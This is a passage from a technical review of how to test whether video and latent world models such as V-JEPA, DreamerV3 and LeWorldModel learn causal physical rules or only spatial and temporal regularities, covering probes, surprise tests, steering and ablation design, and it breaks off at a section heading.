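The last two columns show that training on a false rule, or on no rule, worked slightly better for enstrophy than training on real flow. The rise from 0.73 to 0.93 is therefore not good evidence that the JEPA learned about fluids by predicting them. The viscosity row is the most relevant to causal structure, because viscosity is a parameter of the law itself, and the JEPA trained on real flow did no better there than random weights.

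Modgil notes that the comparison is imperfect because the false dynamics change more slowly from frame to frame, which makes them easier to predict, and because the still-frame model was helped by altered copies that the JEPAs did not receive. The experiment covers only one simulator and one small encoder, but it shows that a model can beat an untrained network on physical quantities for reasons unrelated to the physics.

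### Surprise tests

Surprise tests evaluate the predictor as well as the encoder, and they don't require a probe. They come from developmental psychology, where researchers infer what infants expect from how long the infants look at an impossible event. For a world model, "surprise" means prediction error.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied a surprise test to V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting the latents of masked regions in ordinary videos. The test used pairs of videos that match except that one shows an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

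As a control, Garrido and colleagues ran 20 untrained networks, which scored about 51% on IntPhys but 58% on GRASP's tests of support, where an object needs something to rest on. Some benchmarks therefore contain cues that a network can use without any training. Five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA beat the untrained networks on object permanence in IntPhys (86% against 51%), and on support (98% against 58%) and gravity (75% against 55%) in GRASP. They did not do significantly better on solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture precise interactions, and that collisions may be too rare in the training videos.

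V-JEPA did not need training on future prediction to get these results. It normally learns by filling in blocks that stay hidden for the whole video. A version that also hid the last quarter of each video seemed to do slightly worse on IntPhys.

Maes and colleagues ran a simpler surprise test on LeWorldModel. Halfway through a recording, they either moved objects to random positions or changed an object's colour. Moving objects raised surprise significantly in all three environments. Changing colour had a weaker effect that was not significant. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to physical changes than to visual ones.

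### Why teleporting is a weak test

The teleport result fits both explanations, because a copier's error also rises sharply when an object teleports. The bouncing ball shows which events would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the latent stores the ball's position in pixels, and the ball again moves two pixels per frame. The table gives the squared prediction error of the copier, of the free-flight model, and of a model that also has the correct rule for walls. In the teleport, the ball jumps 30 pixels straight up.

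| Event | Copier | Free-flight model | Model with wall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flight | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Teleport | 900 | 904 | 904 |
| Bounce off a wall (possible) | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Passing through a wall (impossible) | 4 | 0 | 16 |

All three models have a huge error at the teleport, so this test cannot distinguish them. At the wall, their errors differ. The copier has the same error whether the ball bounces or passes through. The free-flight model has a larger error when the ball bounces, which is possible, than when it passes through, which is impossible. Only the model with the wall rule has a larger error for the impossible event.

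The colour result does not remove this problem, because if a latent stores position and ignores colour, a copier's error will also rise at a teleport and stay low at a colour change. The difference may therefore reflect what the encoder stores rather than the predictor's rules. In Two-Room and PushT, PLDM's surprise rose significantly at colour changes too, which suggests that its encoder stores more about colour.

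A better test uses impossible events that are at least as smooth as the possible ones. Researchers could show a ball passing through a wall, or an object staying in mid-air after its support is removed, since hanging still is smoother than falling. On PushT, two videos could show the block moving identically, with the pusher touching it in one and stopping just short of it in the other. Researchers can check each pair of videos by calculating the errors of the copier and the free-flight model. If either error is higher for the impossible video, smoothness may explain the result.

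By this standard, the evidence on V-JEPA is mixed. In impossible IntPhys videos, objects may appear from nowhere, vanish, change shape or reverse their path, and most of these changes are abrupt when they happen in view. V-JEPA did worse, as people did, when the event happened behind an obstacle. It also showed no significant gain on solidity and collision, where assuming smoothness leads to the wrong answer or to none. The results on support are the best evidence that V-JEPA has learned more than smoothness, because a model that only copied earlier frames would show no surprise when an unsupported object stayed in place.

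### Do diffusion models encode more physics than V-JEPA?

Researchers also train probes to classify videos as possible or impossible. Unlike a surprise test, a probe needs labelled examples, so it may learn to detect any feature that distinguishes the impossible videos, such as an abrupt change.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, used this method on video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually turning noise into a clip. They ran this process backwards on real videos, from clip to noise in 100 steps, and probed the network's activity along the way. Across IntPhys and InfLevel, linear probes on the diffusion model WAN-1.3B classified 81% of videos correctly, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA. Probes on the compressed video that a diffusion network receives as input scored only 50%, so the network itself makes the difference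 readable.

These percentages are averages over all layers, which may put V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that V-JEPA 2 is near chance on IntPhys in the first third of its layers, then rises quickly to between 85% and 95%. WAN's best layer reached 89% in the test by Esmati and colleagues.

The ranking also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared the diffusion model LTX-Video with V-JEPA and with VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing masked pixels. It used two newer benchmarks with stricter scoring. On IntPhys2, both possible clips in a scene must rank above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. On MVP, the probe must classify both videos in a pair correctly.

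| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |

The attentive probes can compare different moments in a video, whereas the linear probes receive an average over the whole clip. LTX-Video does slightly better than the other two models with linear probes and clearly worse with attentive ones. The finding of Esmati and colleagues therefore seems to reflect how directly the models encode the information, not which model contains more of it.

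Esmati and colleagues also point out that diffusion models can generate videos that break physical laws encoded in their internal states. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use.

### Tests that alter the network

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its internal activity and measure the effect on its output. The layers where information is easiest to read are not always the most important ones. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to WAN's 30 layers one at a time, noise in about the third to fifth layers reduced the plausibility of the generated videos most, although probes worked best around layer 22. This may be partly because noise in an early layer affects every layer after it.

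Joseph and colleagues made a more selective change to the transformer's attention, which combines information from different parts of the video. They suppressed attention between nearby patches and moments, only in the layers where physical information first becomes readable. The R² for an object's direction of motion fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying photographs barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%, so the damage was specific to motion. This shows that the network depends on local comparisons. Both explanations predict this dependence, because detecting a break in smoothness and applying a law of motion each require comparing neighbouring moments.

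Joseph and colleagues also found little sign that V-JEPA 2 works like a physics engine, which would compute an object's direction once and reuse it for other judgements. The part of the latent space that separates possible from impossible videos overlaps by only 7–13% with the part that encodes direction. They take this as evidence that the model uses task-specific heuristics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because detecting that an object has vanished or changed shape does not require computing which way it was moving.

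Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers push the latent along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes to match. Modgil tried this on models that compress a flow field and then redraw it. One direction correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with how the flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls, but pushing the latent along it barely changed the redrawn field. Modgil then rebuilt the model so that the decoder could get a reliable version of this quantity only through a small separate code. In three of five training runs, a direction appeared that properly controlled the quantity. A decoder may therefore not use information that a probe can read if it has another source for it.

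Steering can also fail because the information is spread over many directions. Joseph and colleagues could change the motion angle that a probe decoded from V-JEPA 2 only by steering along dozens of directions at once. When they steered along just one, the decoded angle stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. They measured the effect with a probe on the encoder, so the experiment does not show how V-JEPA 2's forecasts would change.

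Zhang pushed IRIS's hidden state along the probe direction for the ball or the paddle and measured how the predicted tokens changed. Larger pushes changed them more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations. However, a large enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The correlations also reflect only how much the predictions changed, so they would be just as high if a push meant to move the ball right made it vanish.

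Zhang also replaced each of IRIS's 16 tokens in turn. In Breakout, the most important token covered the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. In Pong, a token's importance barely correlated with its distance from the ball (0.13), even though the ball's movement determines who scores.

### Five frozen models of Pong

The most demanding test is to use the model in place of the environment. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five world models in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. The models came from agents that alternate between learning in the real game and practicing inside the model, so new data from the real game keeps correcting the model during normal training. Lu and colleagues froze each finished model, trained a new agent entirely inside it, and then let that agent play real Pong, where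 scores run from −21 to 21.

| World model | Original agent | New agent trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

They also ran rollouts in which a separately trained player chose the actions. In the examples they show, the ball disappears in DreamerV3 and reverses for no reason in Simulus, the player's paddle disappears in DIAMOND, and STORM fails to respond to actions.

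Zhang's linear probes read the ball's position in Pong from DIAMOND with an R² of 0.98. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of DIAMOND, so the comparison with their results is indirect, but it suggests that a model can encode the ball's position almost perfectly and still simulate the game poorly.

These models may have learned some rules despite their low scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that each model only has to be accurate in situations like those the current agent reaches, while a new agent starting from scratch will reach many others. They tested this by freezing models partway through training while the agent kept learning. The agents using DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but the one using Simulus did not, so the suggestion explains only part of the gap.

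Another part may come from the ball's small size. When Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, new agents trained on images from the frozen models gained between 6 and 12 points in four of the five cases, while STORM's score did not improve. All the scores remained far below 21. Like LeWorldModel's failure on SLIM, the gains suggest that the usual training loss gives too little weight to small objects.

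### From readable to correct

If a probe can decode a quantity from the encoder's output, the encoder preserves that quantity. If the probe also does better on the trained model than on an untrained one and one trained on false dynamics, learning the true dynamics probably helped. Changing the representation along the direction that encodes the quantity can show that the network uses it, if equally large changes in random directions have less effect.

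Neither result shows that the model's dynamics are correct, which requires comparing its predictions with the environment. In the ball example, a researcher could shift the ball four pixels towards the wall in the model's hidden state and continue the rollout. At two pixels per frame, the predicted bounce should come two frames earlier, as it would in a simulator started from the shifted position. Training a new agent in a frozen model tests the dynamics more broadly, but a failure does not show whether the hidden state had the wrong ball position, the model lacked the rule for bounces, or its predictions did not depend on the actions. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes.

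## How to design an ablation that separates causal rules from spatial regularities

An ablation removes or alters one part of the data, input, architecture, training objective or trained network and leaves the rest unchanged. If performance falls, it depended on that part. To show whether a world model's success comes from causal rules or spatial regularities, an ablation has to remove smoothness or locality while keeping the causal rule, or the reverse. Few ablations do this cleanly, so it helps to work out in advance what each one keeps.

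### Four kinds of data

Smoothness and lawfulness can vary independently, so researchers can train the same model on data with each of the four combinations and compare the results. In lawful data, the past determines the next frame. In lawless data, every frame contains something new that can't be predicted from earlier frames. The table gives the expected squared errors when each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, so that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.

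| Data | Example | Copying | Regularity explanation predicts | Causal explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, lawful | Bouncing ball | 0.10 | 0.10 or less, with errors at bounces | 0 |
| Rough, lawful | Chaotic cellular automaton | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth, lawless | Slowly drifting random field | 0.10 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Rough, lawless | White noise | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smooth rows assume a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between consecutive steps. The squared error of copying is the average of (z′ − z)², which is 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ), or 0.10 here. Surazhsky and colleagues use the same formula for their copying baseline. If the random field follows z′ = ρz + noise, the best possible forecast is 0.95z, with an error of 1 − ρ² = 0.0975. A perfect model of the field therefore has only 2.5% less error than copying, and both explain about 90% of the variance. In white noise, ρ is 0, so copying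 has an error of 2 and the best forecast is the average, with an error of 1.

A model can therefore score well on smooth data without learning about interactions. An error of 0.10 is almost the best possible on the drifting field, but a model with no law of motion gets the same error on the ball.

The two explanations predict the same errors in the lawless rows. These rows are controls that show how well the model scores when there is no interaction to learn. In the ball row, the predictions differ mainly at bounces, because a model that continues the current motion does well everywhere else. They differ most in the row for the cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from the cells around it.

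For example, take a long row of cells that start with random values of +1 or −1. At each step, a cell becomes +1 if its two neighbours differ and −1 if they match. Copying a cell's present value is right half the time, and each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the mean squared error is 2. A cell's next value has no correlation with its present value or with either neighbour alone, so no weighted sum of the cells can get the error below 1. Copying and linear prediction therefore do no better here than on white noise, even though the two neighbours together determine the next value exactly.

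This automaton has no smoothness, but its rule is still local, so it cannot show whether a model needs locality. That can be tested by making each cell depend on two distant cells, with the same wiring throughout, or by permuting the pixels.

A model that fails on the automaton may be unable to learn that kind of rule, so the failure does not show that it relied on smoothness in the ball videos. Training the same predictor on the cell values, without an encoder, helps check this. The two smooth datasets should also match in frame size, amount of data and step-to-step correlation. Otherwise, a difference in results between them could come from one of those factors instead of the law.

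### What common ablations remove and keep

| Ablation | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permutation of pixels | Closeness of related pixels | All information, smoothness in time, the rule |
| Shuffled frames | Motion, smoothness in time, the rule | The content of each frame |
| Shuffled actions | The link between action and outcome | The frames and the range of actions |
| Missing actions | All information about actions | The frames |
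| Shorter context | Older frames | The rule, if the remaining frames determine the state |
| No position encoding | Labels for where each patch lies | The content of each patch |
| Different prediction target | The incentive to encode certain details | The data and, usually, the architecture |
| No regulariser | Protection against collapse | The data, architecture and prediction loss |
| Removal of a trained part | Whatever that part computed | All other weights |

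### Permuting the pixels

A fixed permutation rearranges the pixels in the same way in every frame of every video. In the video of the white ball, the ball becomes 25 scattered white dots. Only 20 of the 4,096 pixels change per frame, as before, and each pixel keeps its history of values. The video is therefore just as smooth in time, and copying the previous frame as the prediction gives exactly the same error.

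In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel. If the pixels are rearranged by a fixed permutation, rearranging the weights in the same way leaves the output unchanged. The initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, so the rearranged weights are as likely a starting point as the originals, and each training step preserves the match between the two networks. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that this symmetry holds for several standard training methods, including Adam. A fixed permutation should therefore change a fully connected network's results only by the ordinary variation between runs.

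A convolutional network applies one small filter, often three pixels by three, at every position in the image. This works well when neighbouring pixels are related and the same patterns appear in many places. After the pixels are permuted, each three-by-three filter covers nine unrelated pixels. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) measured the effect on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, permutation reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 88.9% to 57.3%, while a fully connected network scored 59.3% with or without it. On handwritten digits, the convolutional network lost only 1.3 percentage points.

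For vision transformers, like the one in LeWorldModel, the symmetry argument covers only some pixel permutations. These transformers cut an image into square patches and pass all the pixels of a patch through one fully connected layer. If the position encodings are learned, the argument covers a permutation that only reorders whole patches, but not one that moves individual pixels between patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) found that swapping pixels before the image is cut up hurt a transformer's accuracy far more than changing the position encodings.

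A drop in a world model's performance after a pixel permutation is ambiguous. The model relied on locality, but locality may be what let it learn the rule. A convolutional model can learn how a ball moves once and apply this everywhere, but after a permutation it has to learn the motion separately for each place. If performance stays the same, the result is clearer, because closeness between pixels cannot explain the model's success.

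The permutation has to be the same for every frame. A new one for each frame would also destroy smoothness in time, and the only information left about the ball would be the number of white pixels. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compared both kinds of permutation in a task where a network had to identify which dataset an image came from. Accuracy was 58.5% with the same permutation for every image and 52.2% with a new random one for each image.

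The choice of permutation also matters, because a random one leaves some neighbouring pixels close together. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) used bit reversal, which writes each row and column number in binary and reverses the digits. In an image 32 pixels wide, columns 0 and 1 become columns 0 and 16. Researchers can also disrupt the spatial order gradually. Ivan swapped pixels only within a set distance, and accuracy fell as the distance grew. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), which studies medical images, argues that a steady decline is better evidence than a single shuffle, because it shows that performance follows the amount of spatial order left.

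Most published permutation tests concern classification. In control, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) trained an agent that reached a perfect score of 21 in Pong even with the patches of the screen shuffled. But the agent's architecture is designed to be unaffected by input order, and the agent learned by imitating actions, so the result does not show what a predictive model would do.

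### Changing the frames, context and actions

Shuffling the frames of each video keeps the images but destroys the motion. Retraining the model on shuffled videos shows how much of a probe's score still images can explain. This ablation cannot separate causal rules from the tendency of consecutive frames to look similar, because shuffling removes both.

Reversing the videos would be more selective. Predicting each frame by copying the previous one gives the same error in both directions, but the rule governing the motion can change. In a reversed PushT video, the block follows the retreating pusher as if glued to it. A model that relies only on smoothness should do equally well on forward and reversed videos, whichever it was trained on. The test needs a rule that differs between the two directions, so a ball that bounces without losing energy would not work.

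Spacing frames further apart weakens smoothness without changing the law. The drifting field's correlation between frames falls from 0.95 at one step to about 0.60 at ten. Copying the previous frame then gives an error of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the best forecast. The best forecast's error is therefore 20% lower than copying's at ten steps, compared with 2.5% lower at one.

A model needs at least two frames to predict a ball's flight, because a single frame doesn't show velocity. Cutting the context from ten frames to two therefore removes nothing the law requires, but a model that fails with one frame may still have learned the law. A shorter context can even help a model learn a law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) report that transformers trained on planetary orbits fitted curves when the context was long and computed forces when it was short.

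Researchers usually test whether a model uses actions by giving it the actions from a different recording. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, this raised the pixel error by 98–102% in one experiment and 62–77% in another. The error rose by only 20–26% on unfamiliar data, with substitute actions taken from the same task. The models clearly used their actions, though the last rise may have been smaller partly because actions within a task are similar.

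Shuffling the actions is a better way to measure what the action information contributes than setting them all to zero. Shuffling keeps the values realistic, while a long run of zeros may be unlike anything in the training data. For *LiteNWM* (2026), a navigation model, the error of the chosen trajectories rose by 0.0300 with shuffled actions and by 0.0386 with zeros.

If ablating the actions has a large effect, the model uses them, as *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out, but this doesn't show whether the model's beliefs are stable when the same commands are written in a different form. It also doesn't show that the predicted responses are correct. Testing that requires comparing them with the simulator.

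Shuffling the actions may have no effect for several reasons. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that if all the recordings come from one controller, a model may learn to predict the controller's behaviour and ignore the action input. The action may also have no visible effect. In a simulator studied in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026), swapping the action changed the underlying positions and velocities, but 41.5% of the resulting pairs of images were identical, so no model could have distinguished them. After five steps, 32.7% were still identical. Researchers should therefore check how often the true images differ before they shuffle actions.

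### Changing the architecture or the objective

Without position encoding, a transformer receives a frame as an unordered set of patches. In the video of the ball on a black background, this removes the ball's position almost entirely, because the ball looks the same everywhere. In natural images, the content of a patch often reveals where it belongs, so removing the encoding doesn't guarantee that a model has no spatial information. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained models on images with randomly reordered patches. The models still showed some internal spatial organisation on normal test images, but none when the test images were reordered too.

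Changing the prediction target changes which information is useful for the model to encode. For example, *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, so the model has to infer them from the others. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, the model's accuracy on counterfactual questions was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the same architecture trained without object-level masking. Extra capacity therefore cannot explain the gain.

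Prediction losses are not comparable after such a change, because each version has its own latents. Halving every latent would cut the squared error to a quarter without improving any forecast. Removing SIGReg from LeWorldModel could make the latents collapse and bring the error to zero. A fair comparison measures each version against its own copying baseline and also measures errors in physical units, such as the distance between the predicted and true ball positions.

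Surazhsky and colleagues show why the baseline has to be measured separately. Three models that used the same family of frozen image encoders had copying scores within 0.03 of one another when scored patch by patch. But each model had learned its own encoding of the robot's state, and copying scores for that state differed by up to 0.49.

### Removing parts of a trained network

The simplest ablation is to switch off the predictor. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tested whether models could pick a clip's continuation from 11 candidates, all from the same household video as the clip. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. The paper also tested each model without its predictor, by choosing the candidate most similar to the clip the model had just processed.

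The V-JEPA 2 encoder scored 39.6% without a predictor, and the two versions with one scored 43.7% and 42.4%, gains of only 4.1 and 2.8 points. In the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the predictor raised the score from 44.4% to 73.6%. For continuations of one second, the smaller V-JEPA 2 did worse with its predictor (45.2%) than without it (50.0%). A gain on this test means that the predictor adds information about the future, but not necessarily about causes, because a model that only continues the current motion would also gain.

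Finer ablations remove individual neurons or directions in the latent space. The best controls are specific to the claim being tested. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves number puzzles, using boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Removing the neurons linked to one cell lowered the score of its correct digit by 11.4, measured before conversion to a probability, but raised the other cell's score by 0.66. General damage to the network would have lowered both scores. In *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, removing the directions that encode an object's motion had 43 times the effect of removing random directions.

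Removing a direction doesn't always remove the information it encodes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, because other directions held the same information. A small effect on the task therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't need the information. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size, most of the task performance turned out to depend on some representations that had seemed irrelevant.

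### Four controls in InfluenceField

*InfluenceField* (Yang, Wang and Huang, 2026) includes an unusually full set of controls. It tests a system's answers to questions about videos rather than its forecasts. The system adds a module to an existing vision-language model. The module divides the scene into a 14 by 14 grid, learns a matrix of how strongly each location influences every other location, and applies these influences over three steps. Part of its training uses simulated interventions, such as removing an object, and their simulated outcomes.

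The module raised accuracy on the CausalVQA benchmark from 54.3% to 67.4%. The table also gives consistency, which measures how often paired answers about what happened and what would have happened agree or differ as they should.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary transformer block of equal size | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| Module without causal losses | 62.9% | 69.5% |
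| Influences symmetrised at test time | 63.8% | 72.4% |
| Influences reversed at test time | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Random influences at test time | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Interventions paired with the wrong outcomes | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Full system | 67.4% | 78.6% |

The second row is the matched-capacity control. The ordinary block accounts for 4.8 of the 13.1 points gained, the module's structure adds another 2.3, and the causal losses contribute the remaining 6.0. Without these comparisons, a reader might credit the whole gain to causal training, which accounts for less than half of it.

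The version without causal losses also received, as ordinary training data, the altered images that one of those losses uses. This reduces that loss's contribution to 4.5 points but barely improves consistency, so the causal losses matter most for consistency.

Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the learned influences without retraining the system. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points on planning questions and 8.3 on counterfactual questions, but by only 1.8 on descriptive questions, which shows that the system uses their direction. Some of the loss may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, but the small drop on descriptive questions suggests that this was not the main cause.

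The control with shuffled pairs is the most informative. It has the same architecture, loss and intervention data as the full system, and differs only in pairing interventions with the wrong outcomes. Its overall accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as without the loss (64.3%). On counterfactual questions it scored 56.3%, against 59.1% without the loss and 61.0% with correct pairs. On descriptive questions, however, even the wrong pairs raised accuracy from 75.0% without the loss to 78.3%, close to the full system's 79.0%. Most of the loss's benefit on descriptive questions therefore does not come from learning causes.

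Yang and colleagues also prove that fitting ordinary trajectories leaves the causal graph undetermined, for much the same reason that the latents stay mixed in earlier theorems. Consistent with this, the influence matrices from different training runs correlated with each other at 0.91 when training included the intervention loss and at 0.43 when it didn't. In a simulator with 64 variables and a known graph, the F1 score for recovering the links was 0.16 without interventions and rose to 0.34, 0.52 and 0.91 when interventions covered 25%, 50% and 100% of the variables. This graded result is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores that interventions supply the causal information.

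### How ablations mislead

Removing a part from a trained network shows whether that network uses it, while retraining without the part shows whether a network needs it to learn the task. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared the two in networks that label each position in a genetic sequence. On simulated genomes, removing the layers that widen the range of input a network can use reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining without them. On real genomes, it reduced accuracy 16.1 times as much.

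This happened because the networks rescaled their activity by averages over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of all the others. Removing the layers also removed part of this summary, while a retrained network could still use the summary. A world model has the same problem if it normalises its activity over time, because a "short context" would then still contain information from older or even future frames.

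Removing part of a network can also put it into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes work by Hase and Bansal in which removing parts of deep models shifted internal activity to four or five times its normal size. Replacing a part's output with its average instead of zero reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Retraining avoids it, but the network may then learn a different solution.

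Redundancy makes important parts look dispensable when they are removed one at a time. In small transformers that sort sequences, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found a group of components that each lowered accuracy by only 3.1% on average when removed alone. Removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. Researchers should therefore also remove related parts together, and compare the result with removing the same number of unrelated parts.

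An ablation often also reduces the model's capacity. Matching the number of parameters helps, as in InfluenceField, and comparing errors across the four kinds of data provides another check. Suppose an ablation raises the error on the bouncing ball from 0.01 to 0.06. If the error on the drifting field stays near 0.0975, the model has lost something specific to the ball's law, but if that error also rises by 0.05, the ablation has probably damaged the model in general.

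Modest effects are unreliable when measured over only a few training runs. InfluenceField's main results are averages over three runs, and its counterfactual scores vary by about one point from run to run. If two versions each have three runs and vary that much, their average scores must differ by more than about 2.3 points for the usual 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. The intervention loss raises the score on counterfactual questions from 59.1% to 61.0%, which is below this threshold, while both causal losses together raise it by 6.0 points, which is well above it.

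The choice of metric can hide a broken rule even in a well-controlled experiment. Surazhsky and colleagues scored an untrained predictor on a maze task in two ways that differ only in how they group the same errors. The predictor explained 54% of the variance under one grouping and −57% under the other. Its squared error was about 29 times that of a copying baseline under both.

Averaging over many situations also hides errors. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests individual laws, such as free fall, rolling and elastic collision, in separate simulated tasks, so that a failure shows which law a model lacks. MoSim, which models continuous change, predicted a rotating body with an error about 9,000 times smaller than that of a diffusion model, but in Pong, where states change abruptly, its error was eight times larger. Errors can also fall as a forecast goes further ahead. This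 happened with a spinning object, probably because it came to rest and the model then only had to predict no change. Researchers can expose such effects by reporting errors separately for free motion, contact and rest, with a copying baseline for each.

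## Ablations on simulated physical systems

In a simulator, researchers know the true state and the true law at every step, so after each ablation they can check a model's latents and forecasts against both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose three very simple systems because, they reason, a model that can't learn accurate dynamics in these is unlikely to learn them in harder ones.

### Faithful latent dynamics

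Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if its latents lose no information about the state and its predictor does to them what the environment does to the state. Write s for the true state, a for the action and f(s, a) for the state that follows. Write r(s) for the latent that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and f̂ for the learned predictor. The predictor then has to satisfy, for every state and action,

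f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Faithfulness asks for less than the identifiability theorems, because a faithful latent may be any invertible recoding of the state, however twisted.

Latent rollout consistency measures how closely a model satisfies this equation. The model encodes the start of an episode and then predicts H steps ahead using only the recorded actions. Consistency is the R², across episodes, between the predicted latents and the latents the encoder produces from the actual observations. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, and a model that always predicts the average latent scores 0%. However, a model can score highly without encoding the state variables. If every episode had its own fixed background, a model whose latents stored only the background would score 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to read each state variable from the latents.

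A low consistency score shows that the encoder and predictor together fail to track the environment, but not which of them causes the failure. One test on CartPole used the simulator's exact transitions as the predictor and added noise only to the encoder. Consistency collapsed because the rollout amplified small errors in the starting latent, yet the state could still be decoded well with probes and the planner could still earn a high reward.

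### Three models on three systems

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three tasks. In Pendulum a motor must swing a pole upright, in CartPole a moving cart must do the same, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm must touch a target. Three to six numbers describe the full state of each system. They trained each model on each task four times from the true state and four times from images. The test set had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, with random actions designed to reach a wide range of states.

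On CartPole, the models given the true state had consistency scores of 95.2% for DreamerV3, 97.4% for TD-MPC2 and 100.0% for LeWorldModel after ten control steps. With images, the scores were 63.8%, 29.6% and 96.7%. Averaged over the models, rollouts from images got worse faster than rollouts from states and approached the copying baseline as the horizon grew. The image versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite their lower consistency.

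LeWorldModel had the opposite problem. Its image version was 96.7% consistent over ten steps but scored only 151 out of about 1,000 on CartPole, while its state version scored 757.

Consistency compares models in latent spaces of different sizes and shapes, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also decoded the predicted latents into physical quantities and scored those against the simulator. The two scores correlated at 0.81, and the main findings held, although the image models did somewhat better on the physical score. They also tested each model with actions chosen by its own controller, because random actions may lead a model into situations it rarely encounters in use, as Lu and colleagues suspected in Pong. Consistency was then the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher from images.

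### Planning without the reward-trained parts

Besides its dynamics model, TD-MPC2 has separate heads that predict the reward, estimate the long-term value of a state and propose actions. Its normal controller plans only three steps ahead and uses the value estimate for everything after that, so dynamics predictions that become inaccurate after a few steps need not hurt its performance.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these heads and planned with the frozen dynamics alone, using three training runs per condition. A probe converted each predicted latent into a physical state, and the planner searched for actions that would bring those states close to the goal. They varied the planning horizon, from 1 to 75 steps on the swing-up tasks, where each planning step covers two simulator steps.

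On Pendulum and CartPole, planning up to ten steps ahead gave rewards close to those of random actions. The pole has to swing back and forth to gain height, and such a short plan ends before the swinging raises the reward. With 20 to 50 steps, the state version of TD-MPC2 recovered its normal reward of about 900, so its dynamics were good enough for control without the heads. The image version levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, so much of its success with the normal controller must have come from the heads. Probe errors on predicted latents may account for some of the shortfall, though the state version also relied on a probe and still reached its normal reward.

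Both versions scored about 950 on Reacher with a lookahead of a single step, so success on that task is poor evidence that a model can predict far into the future.

The need for long plans also helps explain LeWorldModel's failure on CartPole. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, the swing-up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 control steps, so a model can be accurate for 10 or even 30 steps and still be useless for planning it.

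### Taking velocity away and putting it back

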